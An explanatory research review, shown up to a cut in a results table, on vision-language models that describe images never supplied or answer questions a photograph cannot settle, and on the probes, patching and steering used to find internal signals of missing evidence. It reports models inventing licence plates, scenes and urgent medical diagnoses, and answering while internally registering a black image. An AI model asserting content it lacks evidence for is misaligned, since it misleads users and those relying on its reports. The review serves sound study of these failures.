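# Do vision-language models resist describing what an image does not show, and what internal signals reveal it?

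## What counts as fabricating visual content, and how does an image reach the answer?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and replies in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and documents, and answer questions about pictures. Sometimes a question asks about something the picture does not contain, and the model answers anyway. Researchers usually call the result a hallucination. Fabrication, a plainer word for it, means stating visual content that the supplied image does not support, or describing an image when none was supplied.

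*Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025), by Kim, Ryu and colleagues, uses the example of a photograph of a woman in denim overalls and the question "Is the woman wearing a denim dress?" "No, she is wearing overalls" is a correct denial, because the image settles the question and the answer agrees with it. "The picture does not show enough to tell" is an evidence-based refusal, in which the model withholds an answer and gives missing visual evidence as its reason. That would be a mistake when the overalls are in plain view, but it would be right if the photograph stopped at the woman's shoulders. "Yes" is a fabrication. A bare "No" is harder to classify, because it may be a correct denial or a lucky guess by a model that would have said "No" to any picture. In the paper's own illustration, the "No" comes from a detector that Kim and colleagues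 attached to the model to override its answer, so a reader can infer very little from the word alone about how it was produced.

Asking the same yes-or-no question about two different pictures helps show whether a model is using the image or guessing. Kim and colleagues built 600 pairs of images that differ in a single element, such as a dog lying in a meadow and a dog lying on a bed. A model that answers from the image says "Yes" to one picture and "No" to the other, while a model that always says "Yes" gets half the items right without using the image. LLaVA-1.5, an early open model with 7 billion parameters, often said "Yes" even when the question named the wrong thing. It was right on 95.2% of the questions whose true answer was "Yes" but only 48.0% of those whose true answer was "No". Poor image processing does not explain the gap, because the same model correctly answered 88.6% of open-ended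 questions such as "What is the dog lying on?" Not every model favors "Yes" this way. Gemma 3, a later model with 12 billion parameters, scored 80.3% on the "Yes" items and 86.7% on the "No" items.

Older tests dealt mainly with objects. CHAIR, from 2018, counts the objects in a model's caption that are missing from a reference list for the photograph, and POPE, from 2023, uses yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present.

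### The path from the image to the answer

Most current models have three parts, as *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) describes. A vision encoder, a network trained on images, cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector of numbers. A projection layer converts these vectors to the length that the language model uses for words, which produces the image tokens. The language model (the decoder) then processes the image tokens and the question's tokens in the same way, as one sequence in which the image tokens usually come first. In the set-up used in *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025), a 952 by 952 pixel image becomes 1,156 image tokens, one for each 28 by 28 pixel square. The question about the dress adds about ten text tokens.

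The decoder is a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a hidden state, a vector that the layer updates by addition:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to every token up to the current one and copies a weighted mixture of their contents to the current position. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Its neurons respond to patterns in the hidden state and add content associated with them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, models often retrieve factual knowledge in this part.

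In the standard design, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. If the image comes first, the question can't affect the hidden states at the image's positions, and the model combines image and question at the question's tokens. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) traced this in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, using simple diagrams of coloured shapes and arrows with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The projection into image tokens preserved most of the information they tested for. When the question named a particular shape, information about that shape became much easier to read at the tokens that named it.

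After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. "Yes" and "No" are two entries in that vocabulary. No separate component compares the question with the picture before the model generates the first word. The language model has already learned from text which answers usually follow which questions, so it can produce a fluent reply whatever the image tokens contain. If the model does check its answer against the image, it must have learned to do so within its layers during training.

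A minority of models use cross-attention, a design that Flamingo made popular, in which dedicated attention layers let text tokens draw on image vectors kept outside the text sequence. Later layers usually do not update those vectors. Böhle and colleagues note that such models have lagged on charts and documents, but they narrowed the gap to a few percent on most benchmarks by training both designs in the same way. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a current example, in which 12 of the decoder's 48 layers attend to the image and the other 36 process only text. Findings about hidden states at image positions in a standard decoder may have no direct counterpart in these models.

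### Four ways for evidence to be missing

A question is unanswerable if nobody could determine its answer from the supplied image. Visual evidence can be inadequate in several ways, which differ in what reaches the decoder and what a good reply would be.

| Situation | Example | What reaches the decoder | Fitting reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | "What is the woman in this photo wearing?", with nothing attached | Text tokens only | Point out that no image arrived |
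| Blank image | The same question with a plain white picture | Image tokens with no trace of a woman | Say that the picture is blank |
| Real image without the needed detail | "Who made the overalls?", with no label in view | A full description of the scene, minus the maker | Decline and say what is missing |
| False premise | "What colour is the woman's denim dress?" | Image tokens that conflict with the question | Correct the question |

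A mirage occurs when a model answers as though it had seen an image, but none was supplied. This case should be the easiest to check, since ordinary software could detect that an image is absent without examining any pixels. A blank image is slightly harder to detect because the encoder still produces tokens for it. A missing detail is harder still, because the scene is rich and relevant, and the model has to recognize that one particular fact is not in it.

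A question with a false premise is difficult in a different way, because the model has to reject the premise to answer well. If the woman in an image is not wearing a denim dress, a model asked "Is the woman wearing a denim dress?" can answer "No". But "What colour is the woman's denim dress?" presupposes the dress, so any colour the model names is a fabrication.

Benchmarks tend to mix these situations with others. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues base the experiments in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) on MoHoBench, a set of visually unanswerable questions. Of their 900 test questions, 222 need context from outside the image, 188 have false premises, 185 have vague descriptions and 305 are subjective or philosophical. No photograph could settle most questions in the last group, so a model might decline them without examining the image. This makes a single refusal rate over the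 whole set hard to interpret.

### Why a refusal is not yet a sign of recognition

Suresh and colleagues also sort refusals by the reason given. A refusal is evidence-based if the reason is that the image provides too little evidence, that it doesn't support the question's premise, or that it is unclear which thing the question refers to. It is a safety refusal if the reason is that the request is harmful or disallowed, and a generic refusal if neither kind of reason is given, as in "I can't answer that". They count a hedged answer as an answer and separately flag mixed responses like "I can't tell from the picture, but it is probably a dress". Without any special instruction, InternVL3-2B, a small open model, declined 125 of the 900 questions, and 48 of those refusals gave no clear reason.

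Even a refusal that cites the image shows only that the model produced a certain sentence. Training can teach a model to answer some kinds of question with "the image does not provide enough information", and the model may then produce the phrase without any internal signal that something is missing. Counting refusals therefore shows only that a model declines. Separate evidence is needed to show that its internal states contain a signal of missing evidence, and further evidence to show that this signal causes the model to decline.

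### Methods for looking inside

Researchers most often look for a sign in the hidden states with a linear probe. They collect hidden states from many examples, label each one (say, "object present" or "object absent"), and fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the vector's entries. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information is present in an accessible form. But a probe can also succeed by using a shortcut. Yoshida and colleagues found that a probe for the colour of a given shape could reach near-perfect accuracy at some image patches by detecting whatever colour was there, whether or not it belonged to the right shape. They removed this shortcut by adding diagrams without the shape. Barez and colleagues also recommend training a second probe on random labels and checking how much better the real probe performs.

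Many studies report a detector's performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen fabricated answer higher than a randomly chosen supported one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC measures ranking, it doesn't show where a system should set the threshold for declining to answer, or how many supported answers it would withhold at that threshold.

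A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions in a large dictionary. These directions are called features. Researchers then name a feature by inspecting the inputs on which it is active. The name is an interpretation and can be wrong, and the dictionary may contain duplicates or features that never become active.

The other methods change something and observe the effect on the output. Ablation removes or neutralises a component. Kim and colleagues, for example, set neurons sensitive to visual absence to zero and compared the effect with zeroing the same number of random neurons. A change in the answers shows that the component matters, but it may still matter if the answers stay the same, since other parts of the network may carry the same information.

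Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another. For example, researchers can run the model on the overalls photograph but replace one of its hidden states with one from a run on a photograph of a dress. If the answer changes to "Yes", the replaced state carried information that the answer depends on. Patching can locate an effect at a particular layer and token, though the result depends on which runs the researchers compare.

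Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs. Suresh and colleagues took the average hidden state over questions that a model refused, subtracted the average over questions that it answered, and used the difference *v* as follows:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the original hidden state and *α* sets the strength of the push. If the model refuses more often after the push, the direction can influence refusal, but as the researchers state, this does not show that the unmodified model uses the direction to work out whether a question has an answer.

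### Readable information and information that drives the answer

How well a probe can read information from a network's activations does not show whether the network uses that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) demonstrates this in a vision transformer, an image network with no language model attached, trained to count black shapes on a grid. Huang and Chang patched activations between an image with two shapes and the same image with one shape removed. In the middle layers, they copied the activation of the shape that appears in both images from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. This changed the count from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count from such positions only poorly. In the final layers, probes read the count from the shapes' positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching those positions had no effect.

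The network in that experiment was small and did a single artificial task, but related gaps appear in larger models. When Yoshida and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on the direction of an arrow, it answered correctly 53.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, even though a linear probe could read the direction from its hidden states. The gap is not total, because interventions on the hidden states showed that the readable signal does contribute to the answer for some properties of the diagrams. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a test on a probe for true and false statements in text-only language models. Features chosen partly by their activation statistics flipped the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as the features most closely aligned with the probe. A probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to what the model uses, and finding that out requires intervening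 on the model.

An internal signal counts as a check on visual evidence only if it depends on the image. If a question asks about a woman's dress and the image shows her in overalls, replacing it with an image of a woman in a dress should change the signal, even though the question stays the same. A signal that tracks only the question's wording would not be such a check, though it could predict fabrication fairly well because some kinds of question are so often unanswerable.

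The signal must also arise before the answer, because one that appears only after the model outputs "Yes" may be a result of that output. Kogilathota and colleagues therefore read hidden states at the last token of the question, before the model has produced a word.

Finally, the signal has to change the answer. Removing it should make fabrication more likely, and strengthening it should make fabrication less likely. Both effects should be larger than those of a random disturbance of the same size, and answers that the image does support should stay the same. Without that last condition, anything that made "No" more probable for every question would pass, even though it would make the answer about the overalls wrong while correcting the one about the dress.

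## What do models do when the image is missing or blank?

Any description of an image that was never supplied must be a fabrication. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) used this fact to test commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, about things like chest X-rays, handwritten notes, licence plates, paintings and circuit diagrams. They sent the questions through the developers' programming interfaces (APIs) as plain text, with no image and no further instructions. If a question could pass for general knowledge, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image."

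Averaged over the categories, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described nonexistent images more than 60% of the time. Newer versions of a model sometimes did so more often than older ones. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate reading "BYR 3342" and a crowd of exactly ninety-eight people. When asked which celestial object the image showed, GPT-4.1 named Saturn and cited its rings, Gemini 3 Pro named Mars and cited a polar ice cap, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the Moon.

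GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty. Replies that did neither counted as mirages. These could include refusals on other grounds, such as a statement that the model does not interpret medical scans, so the mirage rate may be somewhat too high.

The prompt's wording made a large difference. When Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with a common evaluation instruction, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction is supposed to keep a model close to the image, but it also implies that there is one. The researchers saw fewer mirages in the developers' chat apps than through the APIs, and they suspect that the apps have extra guardrails. Adding the false line "Number of attachments: 1" brought the apps' rates up to similar levels.

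They used a similar line with Gemini 3 Pro, telling it that the prompt had one attachment, naming a type of image (a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain scan, a chest X-ray or a pathology slide) and asking for a final diagnosis. Over 200 runs of each prompt, the model diagnosed a disease far more often than it reported normal findings or refused. Common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. This does not show how the model would respond to a neutral prompt, since they told it that an image existed. The setup resembles a failed upload in which the software still reports an attachment.

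### When the prompt dictates the form of the answer

OpenAI ran its own missing-image test by removing all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI classified 87% of replies from o3, its earlier reasoning model, as deceptive, compared with 9% from GPT-5's reasoning version. During training, OpenAI had given the newer model requests with important content removed, including questions about unavailable images, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do the task, so the test was much like its training.

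The results looked worse four months later in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Some CharXiv prompts include instructions like "Only output an integer", so the update reports results separately for strict and lenient output instructions. With strict instructions, GPT-5.1 Thinking attempted an answer 34.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 88.8%. With lenient instructions, the rates were 34.1% and 54%.

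OpenAI attributes part of the rise to a conflict between following instructions and abstaining, which GPT-5.2 tended to resolve by following the instruction. That could explain why GPT-5.2 attempted an answer more often on strict prompts (88.8%) than on lenient ones (54%). It can't explain the rise from 34.1% to 54% on the lenient prompts, where the model had room to mention the missing chart. A strict format also doesn't force a model to invent something, since GPT-5.1 attempted an answer equally often under both kinds of prompt. The GPT-5 figure of 9% is not directly comparable with these, because OpenAI describes the measure as deceptive responses in the earlier card and as attempts to answer in the later one. "Deception" is also a strong word for this behavior, because answering without a chart does not alone show that the model misrepresented anything it had worked out internally.

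A prompt can instead make declining as easy as answering. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) added a third option, "unknown", to yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. They tested seven open models with the intact image, no image, 75% of the image area blacked out, and heavy random noise mixed into the image. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered with "unknown".

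| Model | Intact image | No image | 75% blacked out | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 | 0 | 9 | 78 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1 | 0 | 5 | 81 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Molmo-7B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 16 |

When there was no image, "unknown" was always the correct choice, but six of the seven models never chose it. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B were able to use the option, since they chose it for about four in five of the noisy images. One possible explanation is that noise gives the decoder image tokens that look wrong, whereas a missing image gives it none, so it processes the question like any other text.

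Removing the image changes the probabilities behind a model's answers. Lan and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the first word of the answer, on questions whose true answer was "yes". The models strongly favoured "yes" with the intact image but showed little preference with no image. The output distribution can therefore reflect a lack of evidence even when the model still gives definite answers.

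OpenAI's missing-image figures above end with GPT-5.2. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) report estimates of deception in conversations typical of ChatGPT use, but don't isolate missing images. None of the tests described so far covers GPT-6 Astra, the subject of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), or the Claude and Gemini models that came after Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, though their developers may have tested them. The change between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is a good reason not to assume that a newer model does better.

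### High scores without the picture

A model that answers without an image is sometimes right. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, first with the images or video frames and then with identical prompts but no visual input. They summarise each result as a ratio:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

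Some of that comes from lucky guesses. The questions from VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, have yes-or-no answers, so a model that scores 70% with the images and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%. The prompts also required an answer, and the multiple-choice ones required the model to select exactly one option. A high mirage score therefore shows that a benchmark is a poor test of vision, but not how readily a model would decline to answer if it could.

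Asadi and colleagues' own counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict another claim they make, that for every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, Gemini 3 Pro got 335 of 1,042 right (32%) without images and 68.8% right with them, a gain of 37 percentage points. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical exam questions, it scored 38% without images and gained 40 points with them. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore using these images, even though it also described images that weren't there.

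How well a model can infer answers from the text alone depends on the benchmark. Without images, the seven open models that Lan and colleagues tested fell to between 50% and 57% on POPE, the object-presence test, where guessing gives about 50%. Medical questions often contain far more clues, such as a patient's history and a set of plausible diagnoses. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On a held-out test set, it beat all the frontier multimodal models they compared it with, and the average radiologist by more than 10%. Its score can only have come from the wording of the questions and patterns in how the benchmark was built.

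Asadi and colleagues propose to clean a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the candidate models gets right without the image. On MicroVQA this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. These results exaggerate how much the models' scores depend on questions they can answer without the image. MicroVQA has five options per question, so if three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on about half the questions, and the filter would delete those questions even if answering them required the image. The filter also keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong option, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues caution that the cleaned scores are only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

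They also tested GPT-5.1 with and without telling it that the image was missing. In one condition, they asked the benchmark question without its image and did not mention the omission. In the other, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and its reason. Accuracy was lower in the second condition on all three benchmarks they used for this test. Across the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, the model scored higher in 23 when it was left to assume there was an image, higher in 5 when it was told to guess, and the same in 2.

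Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but builds a plausible picture when left to assume an image, and so draws on patterns that it would otherwise not use. This is possible, but they acknowledge that they did not look inside the model. They tested only GPT-5.1, and the added sentence not only changed the model's information about the image but also asked for a guess and a written reason. Benchmark designers often ask a model to guess without an image to find questions that don't need one. Whether or not this explanation is right, that method can miss some of those questions.

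### Measuring the response to a black image

A black image still produces image tokens, so researchers can compare two runs of the same model that differ only in the content of the image. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, did this with nine open-weight models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions about photographs, once with the real photograph and once with a black image of the same size, which gives 9,000 model-question pairs. The questions covered spatial relations, counting, reasoning with outside knowledge, and the presence of objects.

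For each pair, they then asked whether the black image made the model more likely to say that something was wrong with the picture, whether it changed the probabilities of the words in the answer, and whether the model declined or answered.

For the first, Hong and Quan wrote a short list of statements such as "The image is completely black" and "I cannot determine the answer from this image." They did not wait for the model to produce one. They computed how probable each statement would be as a reply, with the real image and with the black one:

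anomaly score = the largest value, over all statements *a*, of *S*(*a* | black image, question) − *S*(*a* | real image, question)

*S* is the average log-probability per token of the statement. Hong and Quan call this score Latent Anomaly Detection and treat a value above 1.5 as a sign that the model detected the black image. At 1.5, the statement has become about 4.5 times as probable per token.

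The second measure is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At a single position in the answer it is

KL = Σ *P*(*w*) · ln( *P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*) )

where *P*(*w*) is the probability of word *w* with the real image, *Q*(*w*) is its probability with the black one, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. The dependence score, which Hong and Quan call the Visual Necessity Score, averages this over the 30% of positions where the distributions differ most, so that routine words late in the answer don't dilute it. The threshold is 1.0.

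This example, with invented numbers, pairs the question "Is the woman wearing a denim dress?" with the photograph of the woman in overalls. The statement "The image is completely black" has an average log-probability of −6.0 per token with the photograph and −3.2 with the black image, a gain of 2.8. The statement about being unable to determine the answer gains only 0.4. The anomaly score is the larger gain, 2.8, so the pair passes the first threshold.

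Now suppose that only three words could begin the reply, and count just this one position. With the photograph, "No" has probability 0.90, "Yes" 0.08 and "The" 0.02. With the black image they have 0.15, 0.75 and 0.10. The dependence score is then

0.90 · ln(0.90/0.15) + 0.08 · ln(0.08/0.75) + 0.02 · ln(0.02/0.10) ≈ 1.61 − 0.18 − 0.03 = 1.40

which passes the second threshold. The model's most probable first word is now "Yes", so it asserts that a woman in a black rectangle is wearing a denim dress. If the black image had instead left the probabilities at 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03, the divergence would be about 0.01. The model would then be giving nearly the same answer whether or not it had the photograph.

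| Hong and Quan's name | Anomaly score | Dependence score | Reply to the black image | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Refusal | Above 1.5 | Above 1.0 | Declines, or reports that the image is black | 47.8% |
| Visual Sycophancy | Above 1.5 | Above 1.0 | Answers | 28.1% |
| Language Shortcut | Above 1.5 | 1.0 or less | Either | 18.6% |
| Perceptual Blindness | 1.5 or less | Any | Either | 5.6% |

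"Visual Sycophancy" is a misleading name for the second outcome because sycophancy normally means giving way to a user, and here no user pushes for anything. Hong and Quan acknowledge this and suggest "visual akrasia", acting against one's own better evidence, as an alternative. Versions 1 to 4 of their paper also counted many explicit refusals as Visual Sycophancy. Hong and Quan have since withdrawn their claims that this outcome dominates and that refusal has disappeared.

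Judged by the reply alone, the nine models answered a black image about 47% of the time. This is higher than the 28.1% because most of the pairs in the last two rows were also answers, including 1,167 of the 1,672 language shortcuts. A language model sorted the replies into answers and refusals, and its labels were about 95% accurate on 200 that the researchers checked by hand. Some of the answers may not be fabrications, because some questions have a reasonable answer that doesn't depend on the picture. The protocol still counts such an answer as a failure to decline.

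The share of pairs in each outcome also depends on the thresholds. Raising the dependence threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 reduces the second outcome's share from 35.8% to 14.7%.

Hong and Quan checked the labels by having two annotators read the replies for 150 pairs without seeing the scores or the model names. Replies that acknowledged a problem with the image tended to have higher anomaly scores than those that did not, with an AUROC of 0.885. The annotators agreed on 25 pairs in the second outcome. Of these, 20 were direct answers with no hint that anything was wrong, so a user who saw only those replies could not tell that the black image had affected the model.

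### Newer models decline more, larger ones not always

Individual models vary widely around this average. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, the newest Qwen generation in the study, falls under Robust Refusal in 92.7% of pairs, and the 32-billion-parameter version does in 98.0%. Pixtral-12B rarely declined and answered 91.0% of the black-image questions. Molmo2-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had similar accuracy on the real photographs (71.3% for Molmo2-4B), but Molmo2-4B answered 99.4% of the black-image questions and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 45.8%. Age and overall quality do not fully explain these differences. LLaVA-NeXT-7B was among the least accurate models on real photographs but answered 14.2% of the black-image questions.

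Hong and Quan conclude that, within a generation, larger models fabricate more often. Their figures for Llama-3.2-Vision support this. The 11-billion-parameter model answers 45.8% of black-image questions, while the 90-billion-parameter model answers 76.4%. The share of pairs in which the model registers the black image but still answers also rises, from 34.3% to 48.0%.

The results for Qwen2.5-VL are less clear, and they do not show that the model fabricates more as it grows. Between 7 and 72 billion parameters, the share of pairs where the model registers the black image but answers anyway rises from 25.5% to 40.1%. However, refusals also rise, from 46.9% to 55.2%, and the total share of black-image questions answered falls from 45.8% to 40.4%. Language shortcuts fall from 27.5% to 4.7%, which means that many pairs moved from one kind of failure to another. With random noise in place of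 the black image, the 72-billion version answered only 9.4% of questions, compared with 67.9% for the 7-billion version. Both of the largest models also ran in a compressed 4-bit form while the smaller ones did not, which could have affected their behaviour.

In the Qwen family, model generation had a much larger effect than model size. Moving from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to Qwen3-VL-8B cut the share of black-image questions answered from 45.8% to 4.7%, while accuracy on real photographs rose by only three points. Hong and Quan suspect that the later stages of training, where developers teach a model how to respond, caused the drop, but they can't separate this from everything else that changed. When they tried to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B not to answer black-image questions, the share it answered rose to 99.7%.

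Qwen3-VL-8B did almost perfectly in Hong and Quan's test but never chose "unknown" in the experiment by Lan and colleagues. Hong and Quan showed the model a fully black image and let it reply in its own words, while Lan and colleagues gave it fixed options and either no image, a partly black one or a noisy one. The two results are compatible because a model can learn how to reply to black images without being able to recognize missing evidence in general.

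### Detecting a black image is easy

Hong and Quan also trained linear probes to tell the black images from the real ones, using the hidden state at the last text token. At its best layer, the probe reached at least 99% accuracy in every model. In eight of the nine models, accuracy was above 99.6% from the first layer. The exception, Llama-3.2-11B, uses cross-attention, so its text tokens can't access the image until the first cross-attention layer. Its probe reached 100% by layer 4.

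The probe's task is about as easy as it could be, because the black images are identical apart from their size and differ from every photograph in brightness, colour and texture. Any trace of these differences that reaches the last text token is enough to separate the two groups, so the probe can succeed even if the models have no internal signal that nothing is visible. After one layer, the model has hardly begun to relate the question to the image, so success there can't reflect a signal that the question has no answer.

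The same near-perfect accuracy appeared in models that answered 1.1% of the black-image questions and in one that answered 99.4%, so the presence of this information alone does not explain why the first group declines. Hong and Quan claim only that the hidden states encode the picture's absence. They did not test whether the models use that signal when generating a reply.

The probe result is also evidence against one of the four labels, Perceptual Blindness. Hong and Quan define it as an encoder failure that makes black and real images indistinguishable, and Molmo2-4B accounts for 86% of the cases. Yet the probe distinguishes black images from real ones at every layer of Molmo2-4B. The low anomaly score shows only that the black image did little to make a statement about blackness more probable.

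A high anomaly score has a similar limit. In three models, Hong and Quan recomputed the labels with one statement at a time. A single description of the picture, such as one stating that it is completely black, was generally enough to reproduce at least 95% of the labels. Statements about being unable to answer reproduced only 4% to 29%, because they gained too little probability to pass the threshold. The score therefore mainly reflects the fact that "the image is black" is a better description when the picture is black. This shows that the image affected the output, but a model could describe a black image correctly without detecting that the question depends on it. Probes on mirage answers are separate work, because they have to find a signal when there is no image.

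### Pictures with only part of the evidence removed

Most missing evidence in practice is less obvious than a black frame. Lan and colleagues blacked out only the object each question asked about, using POPE questions whose correct answer had been "yes". The seven models answered "yes" 93% to 99% of the time with the intact images, and still did so 67% to 94% of the time with the object's pixels masked. A mask that follows an object's outline leaves a silhouette, which is itself decent evidence of the object. When the researchers blacked out the whole rectangle around the object, the rate dropped to between 44% and 84%.

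They also used an image editor to replace the object with an unrelated one, so that "no" became the correct answer. Six models still answered "yes" in 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) to 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of cases. The rest of the scene was often enough to keep the answer at "yes", much as a kitchen makes a refrigerator likely even when none is visible.

Hong and Quan also replaced the original photograph with an unrelated one that contained none of the objects in the question. Qwen3-VL-32B had answered only 1.1% of the questions about black images, but with the unrelated photographs it asserted objects that the question implied and the picture lacked 14.3% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had answered 40.4% of the questions about black images and asserted absent objects 9.7% of the time with the unrelated photographs. A model's behavior on black images therefore poorly predicts its behavior on a real photograph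 that lacks the answer.

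## Do models register that a real photograph lacks the answer?

To test this on real photographs, researchers need questions that nobody could answer from the picture, but the methods they use to produce such questions often leave traces in the wording or the image.

### Tests that give away the label

In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) checked three earlier benchmarks for these traces. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B either the question without its image or the image without its question. They then trained a small classifier on the hidden state at the last token to predict whether the complete item was answerable. Neither half alone should be enough to predict this, so if the classifier succeeds, the benchmark leaks its labels.

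One of the three, MM-UPD, pairs each solvable multiple-choice question with an unsolvable version. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) describes MM-UPD's three parts: the correct option is missing, the options do not fit the question, or the question does not fit the image. TUBench covers code, geometry, tables and general visual questions, and the tables in its unanswerable questions have blanked-out cells. UNK-VQA alters ordinary image-question pairs, for example by replacing a word, swapping the image or masking an object.

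| Test items | Question only | Image only | Always guessing the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, correct option missing | 99.8% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| MM-UPD, options do not fit the question | 98.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MM-UPD, question does not fit the image | 50.0% | 74.7% | 50.0% |
| TUBench, tables | 50.0% | 99.7% | 50.0% |
| TUBench, general visual questions | 77.9% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
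| UNK-VQA | 54.0% | 52.6% | 53–54% |
| VAD-R, He and Chen's own test | 48.2% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The "question only" input included the answer options, which explains the first two rows. The blanked cells explain the result for tables, since a blank cell reveals the label regardless of the question. UNK-VQA leaks the label much less. He and Chen list a question-only accuracy of 61.5% for its worst subset, but 61.5% of the items in that subset are unanswerable, so a classifier could do equally well by calling every item unanswerable.

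Models may not exploit a leak, because the classifier learned the cue from labelled examples, which a model taking the test does not have. Hasanov and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the MM-UPD questions with the correct option missing. It declined to answer only 32.3% of them, although the text alone predicted the label almost perfectly. Leaks are a bigger problem for research on hidden states, because a probe trained on those questions could reach 99% accuracy by detecting how the options were edited. The result would look like a signal of missing visual evidence.

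### How He and Chen built VAD-R

He and Chen's benchmark, Visual Answerability Diagnosis with Rationales (VAD-R), uses unedited photographs. A large Qwen model wrote questions about them, labelled each as answerable or not, and gave its reasoning. An initial quality check left 30,386 questions. He and Chen then trained a classifier on the question text alone and kept roughly the third of the questions whose labels it was least able to predict. This left 8,357 questions, 4,066 of them labelled "unanswerable".

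Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, examined each of those 4,066 with its photograph and scored it from 0 to 1. He and Chen kept the 926 that scored at least 0.8 and added 926 answerable questions. The test set has 300 questions, half of them unanswerable.

Counting questions make up 44% of the benchmark. The rest ask about the positions of objects, text or symbols, and attributes such as colour. In 52% of the unanswerable questions, the relevant part of the image is too small or lacks detail, and in 44% something hides it (a question can have several reasons). Only 9.5% ask about something absent from the scene. A typical item is therefore more like asking how many buttons on the woman's overalls are fastened when her arm covers half of them than asking about her nonexistent denim dress.

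Models still produced most of the labels. Fewer than a quarter of the unanswerable candidates passed the check, which suggests that many of the original labels were doubtful. The answerable questions did not go through the same check. A human expert reviewed 100 test questions and found 93 annotations correct, 6 wrong and 1 borderline. Qwen3.6-27B checked the questions, sorted the models' replies and also took the test itself. It helped to choose the unanswerable questions, which raises its score for recognising them.

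The evidence that VAD-R does not leak is also weaker than it appears in the table. The classifier had only 300 VAD-R questions to learn from, compared with more than 15,000 for MM-UPD, and it used hidden states from the same model that He and Chen used for filtering. A different model or a larger sample might reveal cues this check missed.

### Answering a question and judging whether it has an answer

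He and Chen tested each model in two ways. For direct answering, the prompt contained only the photograph and the question, and Qwen3.6-27B classified whether the tested model declined to answer because of insufficient visual evidence. For explicit judgment, they added "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?" before the question and asked for only yes or no.

| Model | Direct: declines unanswerable | Direct: answers answerable | Asked: rejects unanswerable | Asked: accepts answerable |
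|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 100.0% | 68.0% | 81.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.0% | 100.0% | 60.3% | 74.2% |
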